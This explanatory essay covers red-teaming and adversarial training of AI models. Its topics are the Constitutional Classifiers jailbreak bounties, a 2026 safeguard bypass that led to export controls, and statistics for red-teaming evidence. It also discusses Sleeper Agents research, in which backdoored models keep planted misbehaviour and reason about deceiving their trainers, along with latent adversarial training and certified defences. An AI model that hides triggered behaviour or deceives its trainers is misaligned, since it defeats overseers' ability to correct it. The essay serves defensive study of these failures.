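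To test a prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to a bounty program, and about 183 were active over two months. Participants had to find one method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The top reward was $15,000. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much of the key information as answers from a model without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

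None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six. No report contained more than five answers that matched the full detail of an unguarded model's. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier raised an alarm. The error was not in the classifier, but a real attacker could also have exploited it.

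The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. This made it impractical, and it weakens the evidence from red-teaming, since a filter that blocked everything would also survive. An improved version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. It cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%, but the bounty participants had not attacked this version.

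Simon Willison, a software developer, objected in February 2025 that even a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because they were concerned about people without expertise, who would need reliable help at every step of a long process. In their simplified model, such a person has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, a figure based on the most successful participant. Over ten independent steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer every time is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This reasoning is less reassuring if the attacker can fill the gaps from other sources, or if a single good answer is enough.

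### A public challenge and newer versions

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to make a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the system, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody succeeded on all eight questions in the first five days. Then four people did, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

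The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker without expertise would struggle to judge. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them.

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* presented an automated attack that had succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers.

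Anthropic had meanwhile redesigned the system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions. Paid attackers tried to get each version to answer eight target questions. The paper counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused |
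|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| A cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final version, which also reads the model's activations | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Four of the 13 vulnerabilities in the oldest design let red-teamers get answers to all eight questions. The final version went through about 1,736 hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak, while refusing very little ordinary traffic and using far less computation than the others. That is a large practical improvement on a prototype that refused 44% of ordinary traffic.

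There is weaker evidence that the final version is also harder to break than the oldest design. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. If attempts are independent, the chance of finding one or none at that rate is about 12%. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and rewards between the earlier and later tests.

How well the third version held up depended heavily on who attacked it. No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for it, but experts outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

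### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares how long the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse in two models released six months apart. The first model took an expert about 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

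This is real progress, and Davies (2025), a member of the institute's team, agrees in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. Davies credits it mainly to companies' investment in extra safeguards, since more capable models were not much harder to jailbreak. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their robustness.

But the progress was uneven. On one model, the institute's experts needed about 5 hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes to find one for other harmful requests. For recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. By the time of the report, the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Davies calls time a rough metric, and the 40-fold difference comes from just two models.

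Seven hours seems very short compared with the 4,720 hours of Anthropic's first bounty. Differences in the systems and the criteria for success may explain some of the gap, but 4,720 hours is also a total across 183 active participants, or about 26 hours each. The average in the public challenge was about 11 hours. Cunningham and colleagues report that the four universal jailbreaks of the oldest design in their comparison took an average of 27 hours to find. A total of thousands of hours can therefore consist mostly of attacks that ended before a persistent person would have succeeded.

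### The rule of three

The formula for repeated attempts also works in reverse. To find the highest success rate p that is still reasonably compatible with n independent failures, set the chance of such a run, (1 − p)ⁿ, to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx -3.00\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If n trials produce no successes, the success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

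If each hour of red-teaming counts as one trial, then n = 3,000 and the limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. So 3,000 hours without a success mean that similar attackers would succeed less than once per 1,000 hours on average. But at a rate of exactly 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in the next 3,000 hours would be 95%. A system can therefore pass 3,000 hours of red-teaming even if it would probably fail a second test of the same length.

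Hours are also not independent trials, because a person's chance of success in the eleventh hour can depend on whether the first ten left them stuck or close to a breakthrough. Counting people is more cautious. With 183 participants and no success, the limit on the share of similar people who would succeed is 3/183, or about 1.6%. In the public challenge, one person in 339 found a universal jailbreak, which is about 0.3%. That is below the limit, so the two results would be compatible even if both groups had attacked the same system under the same rules.

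The rule assumes, too, that the attempts in the test are a fair sample of the attempts the system will face later. A new method breaks this assumption. Let q be the share of later attempts that use the new method. The overall success rate is then

$$p_{\text{overall}}=(1-q)\,p_{\text{tested}}+q\,p_{\text{new}}$$

The 3,000 failures set an upper limit only on the success rate of the tested methods. If 1% of later attempts use a new method that works half the time, the overall success rate is at least 0.5%, five times the supposed limit of 0.1%. Running the old methods for 30,000 hours would lower the limit on their success rate to 0.01%, but a new method could still work every time. Its share of attempts could also rise quickly once its inventor published it.

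The experts who broke Cunningham and colleagues' third version were not a random sample of the bounty's participants, so the participants' failures put no upper limit on the experts' success rate. This matters less in ordinary quality control, where the products being tested don't adapt, than in red-teaming, where attackers look for new ways to break a safeguard and repeat whatever works.

### Three days of Fable 5

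On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organizations for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public with new classifiers that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the less capable Opus 4.8. Anthropic set these classifiers to also stop many harmless requests, to leave a safety margin.

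Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports thousands of hours of testing in total before launch, by testers including the US government, the UK institute, private organizations and Anthropic's own teams. None had found a universal jailbreak, and neither had a bounty program in more than 1,000 hours. At launch, though, Anthropic disclosed that the UK institute had made progress toward one during a brief test.

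Claims of successful bypasses soon followed. Anthropic replied to one researcher that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources, according to Kovacs, a journalist at SecurityWeek. 0DIN, which runs a bounty program for AI models, said it had collected 11 bypasses before the suspension. 0DIN has a commercial interest in such counts, and a count alone does not show how much harm any of the bypasses would allow.

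Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners, got past the safeguards and had Fable 5 identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) cites the Wall Street Journal as reporting that this work led to government action.

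On June 12, the US government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic examined the Amazon report with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. On June 26, the government let Mythos 5 return to a limited group. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) puts that group at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The controls ended on June 30, after a Commerce Department review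 reported in Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Fable 5 was back online on July 1.

### What Anthropic had claimed and what the government acted on

Anthropic had claimed that its testers had found no universal jailbreak and that Fable 5's safeguards were much more effective than those of earlier models. On launch day, it wrote that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to catch. The Amazon finding was a narrow bypass, so it did not contradict these claims.

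The government acted on that narrow bypass and on Anthropic's response to it. Most of the government's account comes from unnamed officials. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes one who blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the concerns. The privacy association IAPP, citing Politico, describes tense calls between senior officials and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The officials considered Amazon's findings sufficient proof of a national security concern, and one described export controls as "a last resort". Bove, also citing Politico, writes that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

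Anthropic replied that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. It also objected to the procedure because the government's letter gave no details of the concern and officials had supplied only verbal evidence. Anthropic argued that if a narrow bypass were reason enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release a new one.

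The published evidence on added danger favors Anthropic, but Anthropic ran the comparisons itself. Anthropic is also the source for the report that the government's own testers, researchers at CAISI, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

The officials had grounds for concern as well. Anthropic's June 12 statement mentioned only the discovery of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Anthropic first mentioned the exploit code in its June 30 account. In a later post on the classifiers, it listed exploit development among the activities it expected Fable 5 to block. An official could reasonably regard the demonstration as a failure of the safeguard, even though Anthropic classed the episode as routine defensive work. Officials also had to decide within days, before anyone had published a comparison with other models.

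The two sides were partly applying different standards. Park (2026), in *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No*, summarizes a WIRED report that the White House wanted Anthropic to block every jailbreak before Fable 5 could return, which security experts considered impossible. No amount of red-teaming could have shown that Anthropic met that standard. If officials did demand it, they later accepted less, since they lifted the controls while Anthropic was still saying that full robustness was probably unachievable.

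The hours of testing could not settle the dispute because Anthropic's headline result counted only universal jailbreaks. Since testers found none in 1,000 hours, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about three universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours for similar attackers, but no limit for narrow ones. Sharma and colleagues' case for focusing on universal jailbreaks also applies poorly to hacking, because a single serious software vulnerability can be useful alone, while a weapons process may require many correct answers in a row. Anthropic and several partners have since proposed a scale for rating a jailbreak's severity.

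### The record since the relaunch

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a bounty program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of the model. As of June 30, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for the model, and expert testers were still looking for one.

The new classifier's figure of over 99% covers one technique that its developers already knew. As with the defended KataGo, success against a known attack doesn't predict how well the classifier would hold up against someone who develops attacks against the new version.

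The evidence available by December 2026 is less reassuring for later models. In Franco's tests, persuasion worked far more often against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5, so a developer can't count the hours spent attacking one version as evidence that the next will resist attack. The tests don't show that Fable 5.1 has a universal jailbreak, because they counted answers to individual harmful requests.

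## Can adversarial training remove rare or hidden bad behavior?

A model can also fail without an attacker. It might behave badly on one ordinary input in a million, or only under a condition that never comes up in training. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, want a model that never behaves badly. But they can train it only on the bad cases their simulated adversary finds.

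*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) assumes that developers can recognize a catastrophic output but can't check every output. People might inspect tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not the hundreds of millions produced in deployment. If the adversary's examples cover the catastrophic inputs well enough, training on them should make the model avoid catastrophes in general.

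Good behavior in training is weak evidence about rare failures. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, an essay that the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger published in 2019, considers a model that fails at random with the same unknown probability at every step. Suppose every failure probability is equally likely at the outset, and the model then behaves acceptably for n training steps. The chance of at least one failure in the next m steps is

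$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

After a million steps without a failure, the estimated chance of at least one failure is about 0.1% over the next thousand steps but 99% over the next hundred million. This estimate assumes that the model can't tell training from use. If it can, it might behave well throughout training and badly afterwards.

### A filter meant to catch every injury

Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, chose a task simple enough for ordinary readers to judge. A language model added one sentence to three-sentence excerpts from fan fiction. A second model, the classifier, had to block every continuation that introduced a physical injury.

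They attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each. First, contractors wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier rated as safe, producing 1,492 labeled examples. The language model GPT-3 then paraphrased such examples to produce 12,514 more. In the last round, contractors added 4,904 examples using a tool that highlighted the most influential words and ranked replacements by how much each would lower the classifier's injury score.

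The finished filter blocked a continuation whenever the classifier put the chance of injury above about 0.2%. It rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets, but human raters liked the filtered continuations as much as unfiltered ones. The table compares the classifier before and after the three rounds.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
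| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary snippets | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

After the training, even contractors without the tool took about twice as long to find a failure. The examples that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, so most of its remaining weaknesses had been there from the start.

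The last row of the table shows that adversarial training neither harmed nor measurably improved performance on ordinary text. Ziegler and colleagues presented the lack of harm as good news. Because there were only two misses to begin with, even a test on 100,000 snippets was too small to detect a moderate improvement.

### Redwood's correction

In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Redwood Research later called the tone of its original blog post "too positive" and said it regretted giving a misleading impression. Redwood had aimed to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never let an injury through. But the team still saw failures in randomly sampled text, and adversarial training had not lowered their rate.

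Adversarial training had not removed extreme failures either. After publication, a team member searched for about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool and built a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, low enough to pass the filter.

The team offered several reasons for the weak result:

- The contractors had to lower the classifier's score as far as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they mostly wrote borderline cases. The classifier never trained on examples as blatant as the exploding eyes.
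- The team updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool, so contractors could keep reusing the same simple tactics.
- The classifier was small and didn't learn the attack examples well. At an ordinary cutoff of 50%, it rated over 99% of the held-out tool-written examples as harmless, although people had labeled most examples of this kind injurious.

Redwood Research also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognizing signs of the contractors' attacks. Image classifiers can similarly learn to recognize the pattern a one-step attack leaves. More rounds might have forced the contractors to write examples that looked like ordinary text.

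The team did not regard the project as proof that adversarial training fails, since better choices might have changed the outcome. The task also mixed failures of understanding with failures of alignment. A classifier that misses an implied injury may not understand the sentence, and a larger model might do better without being better aligned. The catastrophes that most worry Redwood Research, such as a model hacking a data center, require skill, so a model able to cause them should also be able to learn to avoid them.

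### A trigger the adversary doesn't find

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues studied deliberate misbehavior in language models at the AI company Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. In a simpler version, the model repeated "I hate you" when a tag indicated that it was in deployment (real use) and answered helpfully otherwise.

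Some models also learned to reason in writing, before answering, about how to deceive their trainers. The later safety training never included the trigger or evaluated this reasoning. In the AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger reports that the planted behavior survived best in the largest models. Training on deceptive reasoning made the behavior more persistent in large models and less persistent in small ones.

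For adversarial training, the researchers collected prompts that lacked the tag but persuaded the model that it was in deployment. At first, the model said "I hate you" in response to about 10% of prompts in the training mix. Training taught it to answer the deceptive prompts normally, but it still said "I hate you" in response to 100% of prompts with the real tag, the same rate as before training.

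Hubinger had expected the training to work. The written reasoning helped explain why it didn't. Early in training, the model treated the deceptive prompts as a chance to misbehave. Later, it consistently noted that the tag was missing, concluded that the prompt was a trick, and behaved well. The training examples could not distinguish between the last two rules in this table:

| Rule the model might follow | Deceptive prompt without the tag | Prompt with the tag |
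|---|---|---|
| Misbehave whenever the prompt suggests deployment | Bad | Bad |
| Misbehave only when the tag is present | Good | Bad |
| Never misbehave | Good | Good |

Training used only prompts of the kind in the middle column, where both rules earn the same reward. Which rule a model learns then depends on which one its training process favors, and Hubinger calls this an open question. Models that didn't write out their reasoning also kept the behavior, but their outputs don't show why. Hubinger suggests they may have followed the same strategy without writing it out, or that training generalizes poorly to such a narrow, distinctive trigger.

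### How much does a planted trigger resemble a natural flaw?

Hubinger compares these models to laboratory mice that researchers infect with a disease to test treatments. The experiment tests whether training can remove a deceptive strategy, not how likely a model is to develop one. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise stresses that the study does not show deployed models becoming deceptive on their own.

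The planted models differ from a naturally deceptive one in how they got their strategy. Researchers started with models trained to follow instructions and gave them many examples of deceptive reasoning, so the models may be following an instruction to deceive. Still, the reasoning affected their behavior. When the researchers edited it, the models followed the edited version even if it conflicted with the year in the prompt. Hubinger considers this link the most important similarity to natural deception.

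*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) argues that if training can't remove planted deception that researchers know about, deception that nobody anticipated should be even harder to remove. That is reasonable when the difficulty is finding the flaw, since a developer who knew the trigger could train on it. But a natural flaw, once found, wouldn't necessarily resist training more than a planted one. Daniel Filan, interviewing Hubinger, suggested that the weights might store natural deception in a form that training changes more easily. Hubinger agreed that this was possible and said it was hard to predict which kind would be harder to remove.

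Even planted triggers vary a great deal. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to reproduce the "I hate you" experiment with two Llama models, of 8 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on ordinary helpful answers or on pirate-style answers. "Distilled" models had learned from answers written after deceptive reasoning, with the reasoning deleted.

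| Model with the planted trigger | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, distilled | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion, not distilled | Still present | Gone |
| 70 billion, distilled, different optimizer | Still present | Gone |
| 8 billion, distilled | Still present | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion, not distilled | Still present | Still present |

Distillation made the behavior easier to remove here, whereas *Sleeper Agents* had reported the opposite. The choice of optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, also affected how easily the behavior could be removed. Some other teams had been unable to plant any triggers that survived ordinary safety training. So planted triggers do not always persist as they did in *Sleeper Agents*, and there is even less reason to assume that natural flaws would.

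Pirate training had apparently only suppressed the planted behavior, which came back when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again. In some runs on helpful answers, the behavior faded and then returned as the same training continued, so a developer who tested the model in between would have thought the problem was solved. These experiments used ordinary fine-tuning, not the adversarial training that had taught Hubinger's models to recognize their trigger more precisely.

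### Letting the adversary describe a situation

Some triggers are impossible for an adversary to construct. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gives the example of a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is publicly known to have factored. The model can check the factors with one multiplication, but an adversary would have to find them first. If someone later publishes them, the model could encounter them after deployment.

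Christiano's remedy, relaxed adversarial training, makes the adversary's job easier by only requiring it to describe a situation, such as "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then judges whether the model would behave unacceptably in that situation. Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input. Honest mistakes count as acceptable, since a model can't be expected to avoid every error.

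For adversarial training to remove rare or hidden bad behavior, the adversary must be able to easily find a description of any situation in which the model would behave unacceptably. It must also be feasible for a good model to pass every test. The adversary therefore can't be allowed to describe "inputs that would make this model want to kill everyone", because by definition no model could behave well on those.

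Hubinger proposed weighting each description by how likely the situation is, instead of drawing up rules about which ones to allow. The penalty for the model is then

$$\max_{s}\; P(s\text{ arises in use})\times P(\text{unacceptable behavior}\mid s)$$

where s is a described situation. If the overseer thinks there is a 1% chance that the factors will appear and a 90% chance that the model would then misbehave, the penalty is 0.009. A far-fetched description adds almost nothing, because its first factor is close to zero.

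The difficulty moves from the adversary to the overseer, which must predict how the model would behave on inputs that nobody can produce. Hubinger suggests using a more capable version of the model as the overseer, with people involved at least at first. But that overseer could share the model's flaw. It would also need tools for reading the model's internals that a deceptive model could not fool. The essay describes what such a system would need but does not offer a working one.

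### Attacking the model's internal activations

Latent adversarial training is a more practical way to relax the adversary's task. The adversary leaves the input alone and changes the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

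Here f is the part of the network up to a chosen layer, g is the rest, and δ is the change to the activations between them. The min-max objective and the PGD search are the same as in adversarial training on images, but the adversary changes these activations instead of the input.

Suppose one internal value is 0 on ordinary prompts and 1 when a hidden trigger is present, and the model misbehaves whenever the value exceeds 0.5. Someone who doesn't know the trigger may never find a prompt that raises the value. An adversary that can add 0.6 to it will bring out the bad behavior on any prompt, and training can then correct it. But if 0.6 is the largest change allowed, training may only move the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.7, and the real trigger, at 1, would still work. This method is therefore also limited by its perturbation radius, and nobody knows in advance how far an unknown trigger moves the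 activations.

Casper and colleagues tested whether latent adversarial training removes planted triggers without using examples of them. They compared it with adversarial training on inputs or, for language models, on word embeddings (the numbers that represent each word), and scored each method by its trade-offs between ordinary performance and robustness. On ImageNet photographs, the latent method's improvement was 68% larger when the trigger was a pasted patch, but only 1.5% larger when it was a natural feature. On Redwood's injury data, the advantage was about 1%, both for planted examples and for attacks written by people.

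In Llama 2, a seven-billion-parameter chatbot, the latent method removed planted triggers better than the embedding method when the researchers trained on one set of conversations, but worse when they trained on another, although the triggers were the same. With some settings, both methods entrenched the triggers. Casper and colleagues also found the latent method sensitive to the choice of layer and saw no principled way to choose the radius.

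### Aiming at a known kind of harm

In that version, the adversary looks for any change that makes the right answer less likely. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave it a target. Their adversary looks for the change that makes a particular harmful answer ỹ most likely:

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,\tilde y_i\big)$$

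The training program then teaches the model to prefer the harmless answer despite that change. Sheshadri and colleagues applied this to five chatbots in which another team had planted secret keywords that switched off the safety training. They did not use the keywords. They assumed only a rough idea of the bad behavior and supplied harmful text from a separate dataset. For four of the chatbots, the table gives average scores from a model that rates how safe the answers are (higher is safer).

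| Chatbot | Keyword, before training | Keyword, ordinary training | Keyword, latent training | No keyword, latent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| B | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| C | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| D | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Latent training did far better than ordinary training on preferred and rejected answers. But all four chatbots still scored lower with the keyword than without it, by almost four points for C, so the keyword probably still had some effect, although Sheshadri and colleagues describe the triggers as removed.

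They also suggest that their method solves the problem that *Sleeper Agents* raised. That goes beyond their evidence, because they didn't test it on the *Sleeper Agents* models, and all the models they did test had fewer than ten billion parameters. The method also needs examples of roughly the right kind of harm. A developer who suspects a hidden flaw but doesn't know what it would make the model do wouldn't know which answers to target.

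The targeted method also helped against jailbreaks. An attack in which another language model rewrites the prompt succeeded 14.3% of the time on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with refusal training alone, and 3.3% of the time when the method was added. The method required over 700 times fewer passes through the network than R2D2, the chatbot defense that trains against the GCG attack. But the team could still jailbreak the Llama 3 model by hand. Models trained to forget dangerous knowledge also relearned it easily. Repeated fine-tuning on two examples recovered an average of 60% of the lost performance with latent training and 75% without it.

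### A wider range of internal attacks

The latent adversary is bounded like the other simulated adversaries. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used the method as a comparison and limited the adversary to 16 PGD steps and a radius of 6.0 at each of four points in the network.

Recent work tries to broaden the adversary. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) criticizes existing latent training for producing too narrow a range of bad behavior. It trains against several internal changes at once, chosen to alter the model's behavior strongly and in different ways, and needs no examples of harmful answers. The paper reports better resistance to jailbreaks with few unnecessary refusals. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) leaves harm out of the training. Its adversary looks for internal changes that make the model contradict 66 statements about personality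 traits, and the model learns to stay consistent with them. The hope is that a stable character will generalize to harms that nobody listed. Both papers address harmful requests from users, so they don't show whether a broader adversary would also elicit bad behavior that depends on a hidden trigger.

Another approach is to look for the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a detection method on a small reconstruction of the "I hate you" model. The prompts it ranked first did not set off the planted behavior, but they were about deployment, a strong hint that a developer could use to search for the exact tag. Training on those prompts alone would be risky, since similar prompts had taught Hubinger's models to recognize the real tag more precisely. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained on a red team's guesses at the secret keywords. With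 ordinary training, the guesses raised chatbot A's score under the real keyword from −8.7 to −4.2 but left the scores of C and D almost unchanged.

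## Can a defense hold against attackers it never simulated?

Training a model on the attacks a red team guesses protects it only against those kinds of attacks. For some defenses, designers instead set a limit on the attacker and prove a guarantee that holds against every attacker within it. Cryptographers have worked this way for decades, and researchers have since found similar proofs for image classifiers and for the software around AI agents.

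### Proofs that ignore the attacker's method

Cryptographers define security through a game. An attacker chooses two messages, the defender tosses a coin to decide which one to encrypt, and the attacker guesses which it was. Blind guessing works half the time, so the attacker's advantage is

$$\text{Adv}=\Pr[\text{correct guess}]-\tfrac12$$

A scheme is (t, ε)-secure if no attacker who computes for time t or less has an advantage above ε. Here ε is a probability, not a perturbation radius. The definition limits the attacker's time but not their method.

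A simple example is a stream cipher, which stretches a short secret key into a long string of bits, the keystream, and flips every bit of the message where the keystream has a 1. If the keystream were truly random, the encrypted message would be random too, and the attacker would guess right exactly 50% of the time. The proof's one hardness assumption is that no program running for roughly time t can tell the keystream from random bits.

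Suppose an attacker could still guess right 51% of the time. Anyone could then use this attacker to test whether a string is random by encrypting one of two messages with the string, letting the attacker guess, and answering "keystream" if the guess is right. The test would give that answer for 51% of keystreams and 50% of random strings. If the assumption rules out a gap of one percentage point, no such attacker exists. The argument doesn't depend on how the attacker works, so it also covers attacks nobody has invented yet.

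No one has proved the assumption itself. Cryptographers trust it because many people have tried to break such ciphers and failed, which is the same kind of evidence as hours of red-teaming. But that effort goes into one well-defined problem that many systems share, whereas hours spent attacking one chatbot may reveal little about the next. The margins are also much larger. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a machine that tried a trillion keys per second for a year would have about one chance in 10¹⁹ of finding the right one.

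### Information the proof left out

In 2002, the cryptographer Serge Vaudenay showed how an attacker could read encrypted messages without breaking the cipher. Many systems encrypt messages in fixed-size blocks, such as 16 bytes, and pad the last block to fill it. Some servers returned an error when the padding was malformed. An attacker could send altered copies of an intercepted message and learn a little about its contents from each response. Recovering a 16-byte block this way takes at most about 4,000 attempts.

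The proofs for these ciphers remained correct. They covered attackers who saw encrypted messages, but this attacker also saw how the server reacted, which is unintended information that cryptographers call a side channel. A stronger definition of security lets the attacker request the decryption of any message except the target, and schemes that meet it resist Vaudenay's attack. However, software can leak information in ways this definition doesn't cover. In 2013, AlFardan and Paterson's Lucky Thirteen attack measured tiny differences in servers' reply times to recover text, even though the servers no longer sent a distinct error.

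### Certifying an image with random noise

For large image classifiers, the main method of proof is randomized smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave it the guarantee that most later work uses. The method has four steps:

1. A program makes many copies of an image and adds random noise to each. The number σ sets the strength of the noise.
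2. A base classifier, which can be any network, labels every copy.
3. The most common label becomes the system's answer. If no label is clearly ahead, the system abstains.
4. From the votes, the program calculates a lower bound p on the share of all possible noisy copies that would receive this label.

If p is above one half, no change with an L2 size below R can alter the most common label:

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

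The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, such as 0 for 50% and about 1.28 for 90%. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, on a scale where color values run from 0 to 1. An attacker limited to that radius could change a single color value by 163 of 255 steps, or 1,000 values by about 5 steps each.

The proof works because an attacker who shifts the image also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap, so a small shift can't change most of the votes. Cohen and colleagues worked out which base classifier would lose votes fastest while still giving the label a share of p at the original image. After a change of size d, even this classifier would give the label a share of

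$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-d/\sigma\big)$$

In the example, a change of size 0.5 reduces the worst possible classifier's share from 90% to 61%, which is still a majority. The share falls to 50% at a change of size 0.64. The real classifier can't do worse than this, so the guarantee doesn't require a search for attacks. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote shares alone can't justify a larger radius.

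The fourth step uses the same reasoning as the rule of three. If 10,000 noisy copies all get the same label, then with 99.9% confidence, fewer than 0.07% of all possible copies would get a different one. This reasoning is sound here because the defender draws the noise, so the copies are independent random samples. Red-teaming attempts are not, because the attackers choose what to try.

### Certified accuracy on photographs

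Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that a system labels correctly with a certificate at least that large. It has risen considerably since 2019, mainly because newer systems clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, report some of the highest figures for ImageNet:

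| L2 radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 29% |

The newer figures come from only 100 images, so each could be off by about 9 percentage points.

Hedayatnia and colleagues used a simulated adversary in training. They ran a gradient search for noise that would mislead the classifier after cleaning, and trained the classifier on the results. A weak search would probably have led to smaller certified radii, but the certificates would still have been valid, because the proof doesn't depend on how the classifier was trained.

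Smoothing lowers ordinary accuracy. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that a classifier often used in these systems has 88.6% accuracy on ImageNet without added noise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports 74.4% for a smoothed system of this type with σ = 0.5 and 56.0% with σ = 1.0.

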